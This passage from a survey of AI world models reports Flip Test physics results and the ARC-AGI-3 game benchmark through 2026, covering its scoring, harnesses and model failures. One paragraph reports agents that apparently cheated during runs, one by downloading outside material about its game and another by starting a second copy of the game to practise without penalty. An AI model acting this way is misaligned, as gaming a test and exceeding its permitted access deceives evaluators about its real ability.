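Imprecise vision cannot fully explain this failure. Its effect should shrink as the box gets farther from the tipping point, as it does when people judge block towers, but the generators' predictions hardly changed even between boxes far to one side of that point and boxes far to the other. When Luo and colleagues put the correct outcome in the prompt, the best generator passed 74% of pairs, so it could usually draw the correct outcome but had failed to predict it without that help.

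Gemini 4 Argon, a language model that can also process pictures, passed 87% of the realistic pairs when it answered in words and 93% when it could write and run programs to measure the pictures. With the programs, it was also right on 477 of 480 simulated pictures close to a tipping point, compared with 74% when it answered directly. Giving it a physics engine as well changed 4 of 761 predictions.

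Gemini 4 Argon performed best of the systems compared here, and its designers did not have to write a theory of physics into it. It had learned in pretraining what a box and a table edge are and why overhang matters. During the task, it built an explicit description of the objects and their positions, similar to the one PLATO's designers had supplied. But the Flip Test does not show whether it could track a ball that had rolled out of sight, because a single picture showed everything it needed.

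## ARC-AGI-3: new games that presuppose only core knowledge

Unlike the Flip Test, ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to act to learn. It is a set of 135 small video games in which the player must discover what the things on the screen do and what counts as winning. The designers intended the games to presuppose only core knowledge, as the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3*. The best AI score rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November.

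### From puzzles to games

François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, started the ARC-AGI series in 2019, when he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently someone acquires new skills. On that view, practising for a test should help as little as possible. The first two versions consist of coloured-grid puzzles, like those Do and colleagues gave their networks, each with a hidden rule. The best program of 2020 searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the puzzles. Language models also did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer.

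The ARC Prize Foundation believes that companies' models have since trained, deliberately or not, on enormous numbers of puzzles like ARC's. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to colours the way ARC does (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its numbering. ARC-AGI-3 therefore has only 25 public games, as a demonstration. The other 110 are private, harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. The foundation uses half of them to test companies' models and half for its yearly competition.

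### What the games assume

Every game takes place on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, and nobody explains the controls or the goal. The first level is easy and shows roughly how the game works. Later levels combine what the player had to learn in earlier ones.

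The designers may rely on four kinds of knowledge:

- Objectness: things hold together, persist, move, collide and can hide one another.
- Basic geometry and topology: symmetry, rotation, holes, and the difference between inside and outside.
- Basic physics: gravity, momentum and bouncing.
- Agentness: some objects pursue goals.

The games must not use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, or conventions such as green for "go". Dubey and colleagues denied their players similar clues by replacing pictures with plain blocks.

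ARC Prize's list includes more than Spelke attributes to young infants, since four-month-olds show little sign of expecting gravity or inertia. At least one game also gives the player three lives, a video game convention. So the games presuppose roughly what adults everywhere share, and success at them is weak evidence about what is innate.

### Scoring by actions

ARC Prize scores a system by how many actions it takes, because each action is a piece of experience with the game. Thinking between actions is free. If h is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, and a is the number the system took, then

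level score = (h / a)²

Suppose the median person completes a level in 20 actions. A system that takes 40 gets (20/40)² = 25% of the credit, and one that takes 80 gets about 6%. In its official tests, ARC Prize stops a system at five times the human count, here 100 actions, so a system that completes the level scores at least 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6, out of a total of 21. A system that completes the first three levels at the median person's pace and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or about 29%. If it completes only the first, it scores 4.8%.

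The original rules were slightly stricter. They compared systems with the second-best person on each level and capped every level at 100%. As ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains, one unlucky early choice could make a full score on a level impossible. ARC Prize switched to the median person and raised the cap to 115%, so that efficient play on some levels can make up for a poor result on another. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

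ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten members of the public who tried each game finished it on their first attempt. The human study lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

### Under 1% in March

At the launch in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A system that completed only the first level of every six-level game, at the median person's pace, would score about ten times as much.

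The models could read the grid well enough. On a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% when researchers at Duke University gave it a harness that let it search its own history with code. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that specially engineered harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games, and kept its official harness minimal. Its instructions tell the model only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to reply.

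ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. AI coding tools compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. The most common failure was that a model noticed what an action did but didn't turn this into a rule it could plan with. In one game, the player has to rotate a container the right way and then dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus knew by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another apply the paint, but it never worked out that it had to do one and then the other.

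The models also kept mistaking new games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and other familiar ones, and wasted actions on moves that would have made sense in those games. Even winning a level could mislead them. Opus completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It never recovered on the second level, which required pushing.

This evidence comes from what the models wrote about their play, which may not fully reflect how they chose their actions. For GPT-5.5, it also came from separate runs in which ARC Prize asked for more explanation. Still, the models clearly had pieces of causal knowledge without a world model that connected them. Noticing objects was not enough to play well either. Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reproduces a note in which ARC Prize credited the next Claude model with reading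 the games "as objects & systems, not pictures", yet that model scored 1.5%.

### Making the agent write down the rules

If the models' trouble was a missing world model, a harness could require them to build one. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, described such a harness in May. A coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, had to express its theory of each game as a Python program, much as TheoryCoder does:

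1. The agent writes a program that predicts how each action will change the grid.
2. A checking tool replays every recorded move in the program and reports any cell that comes out wrong.
3. The agent simplifies the program, replacing special cases with general rules.
4. It searches for a winning sequence of moves inside the program, then plays that sequence in the real game and stops at the first wrong prediction.

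With GPT-5.5, the agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%. GPT-5.5's official score of 0.43% was on the harder private games, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Rodionov suspects that the agent often failed because it settled on a wrong program too early and kept refining it.

An agent that can run code may also find ways to cheat. In earlier runs, which Rodionov discarded, one agent appears to have downloaded outside material about its game, and another appears to have started a second copy of the game where it could try moves without penalty. Rodionov then cut off general internet access and removed every mention of ARC from the files the agent could see.

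*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a harness called Schema. In Schema, the model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties to track, then writes a program for how these change. Schema scored about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues replayed any game that scored below 80%, either with Fable 5 or with more reasoning effort, and kept the better result, so these are not first-attempt scores.

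### Does the agent need a program?

Rodionov's first agent and Schema each combined several aids, so their scores do not show which ones mattered. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of a simpler agent on the public games. The first had to keep a written description of how the game worked. The second also had to maintain a program. The third received extra prompts to simplify that program, and the fourth also had to check it against the recorded moves.

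| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | With program | With simplifying | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | – | – | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | – | – | 98.8% |

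With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, every version scored higher with more reasoning effort, and higher with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4. These gains were often larger than the differences between versions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the version with checking was already near the top of the scale, and maximum effort did not raise its score. Having to maintain a program did not reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered the score at both levels of effort, perhaps because it took attention away from playing. The version with checking always scored highest, though sometimes only slightly, and it used roughly two to three times as much computation as the version with a description only. Each version played each game once, so small differences may be chance.

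With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the description-only version completed all 183 public levels in 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baseline of 17,135. A capable model therefore doesn't need a permanent program. But this version still had to write down its theory of the game, and it could run short programs at any time. Rodionov compared ways of keeping a world model and did not test a version without one. GPT-5.6 Sol was also released after the public games, so its training data may have included material about them.

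### What the standard harness forgets

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in ARC Prize's official test in July. With the same harness, it scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI attributes much of this poor performance to the harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Even at one character per cell, that limit allows only 42 pictures of the grid.

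OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of discarding it. The model's score on the public games rose to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Rodionov's description-only agent, which could also store files and run code, scored 96% on the same games using the same model.

The lowest official scores therefore partly measured forgetting. A model that has to work out the game again before each move may be able to discover the rules, but it benefits little from doing so. Forgetting doesn't explain every failure in the spring replays, since Opus 4.7 also misunderstood levels it had just won.

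### GPT-6 Astra and its notes

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a much larger advance. On private games, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Across settings of reasoning effort, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness but was always at least 96.7% with the adapter.

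At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, so Astra was more efficient than most of the people who succeeded. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

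Astra was efficient in its actions, but that run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. People had to finish within half an hour.

With the standard harness, Astra chose what to write down for later moves. It recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it invented as it played. One note, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", means that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms, which Astra identified by their colour numbers. A third lists the cells to click to rotate or lengthen a mechanism.

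ARC Prize had seen such notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and compact. When researchers let Astra write code as well, it built a separate set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and guard patrols, and checked the program's predictions against what happened.

### November and the December competition

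Newer models had reached the top of the scale by the end of the year. The table shows the scores for three of them, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both came out in November. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%, but Fable 5.2 did better with the standard harness, where a model depends more on what it writes down. Gemini 4 Argon's score nearly doubled with the adapter, so a ranking on one harness doesn't reliably predict the ranking on the other.

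ARC Prize also runs a competition for outside teams. According to *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, entries have no internet access while they play, so they cannot use a large company's model, and teams must publish their code to win prizes. In the December 4 results, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remained unclaimed.

The same laboratory, Tufa Labs, had won a trial competition in August 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. Its entry was a convolutional network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture and otherwise relied on trying many actions. By June 2026, when ARC Prize (2026) awarded a mid-competition prize, Tufa Labs was using a small language model that wrote and ran Python as it played.

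### Where the models' knowledge of objects came from

The standard instructions contain nothing about objects or physics, and the adapter gives a model a better memory without adding any theory of games. General training therefore seems to have been enough without built-in core knowledge, which supports Sutton's side of the argument. Pretraining can apparently give a network a dependable grasp of objects and collisions in simple grid games, which partly answers a question left open by the 2025 reassessment by Griffiths, Lake and others.

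Hand-built core knowledge has achieved much less on the ARC tests so far. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that has no neural network and searches for a rule using pattern-matchers based on core knowledge. It scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91% on private ones. But the program costs less than a hundredth of a cent per puzzle.

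Astra's training may have been less general than "general training" implies, however. ARC Prize does not report what Astra trained on. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain its results because the games are private, but OpenAI could have trained it on large numbers of similar games. Astra would then still have learned its knowledge of objects, but from practice much closer to the test.

The solutions look much like what Lake and colleagues wanted in 2017. Astra's notes describe separate objects that persist from one move to the next and state what the controls do to them, so they record an object-based causal model. EMPA received its objects and a language for its rules, whereas Astra had to pick out the objects from the grid and devise its own notation. In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 often knew what a key did but still could not plan, which also suggests that such a model matters.

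It is harder to say how much the objects in Astra's notes helped it play. ARC Prize selected the examples from the notes, and did not test whether Astra would play worse with notes that left objects out. The games were also made out of objects, like AXIOM's, so any accurate account of their rules would probably mention objects.

These two interpretations are compatible, because one is about where the models' knowledge came from and the other is about the form it took. The models most likely learned general ideas about objects, causes and games in pretraining, then built a model of each particular game as they played. People who already had those ideas produced much of the training data. When GPT-5.5 mistook new games for Tetris or Sokoban, it was drawing on knowledge of games that people had designed. Astra's success is therefore weak evidence about what an infant, or a network trained only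 on video, could learn without such help.

ARC Prize does not think Astra has reached general intelligence, and points out that the games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and definite goals. The games also remove much of the work of perception, since each cell has one exact colour and nothing happens while the system thinks. Exact rules also make mistakes easier to correct. In Rodionov's harness, a single wrong cell shows that the agent's program needs fixing, whereas a robot's prediction may be slightly off because its theory is wrong or only because its camera is noisy.
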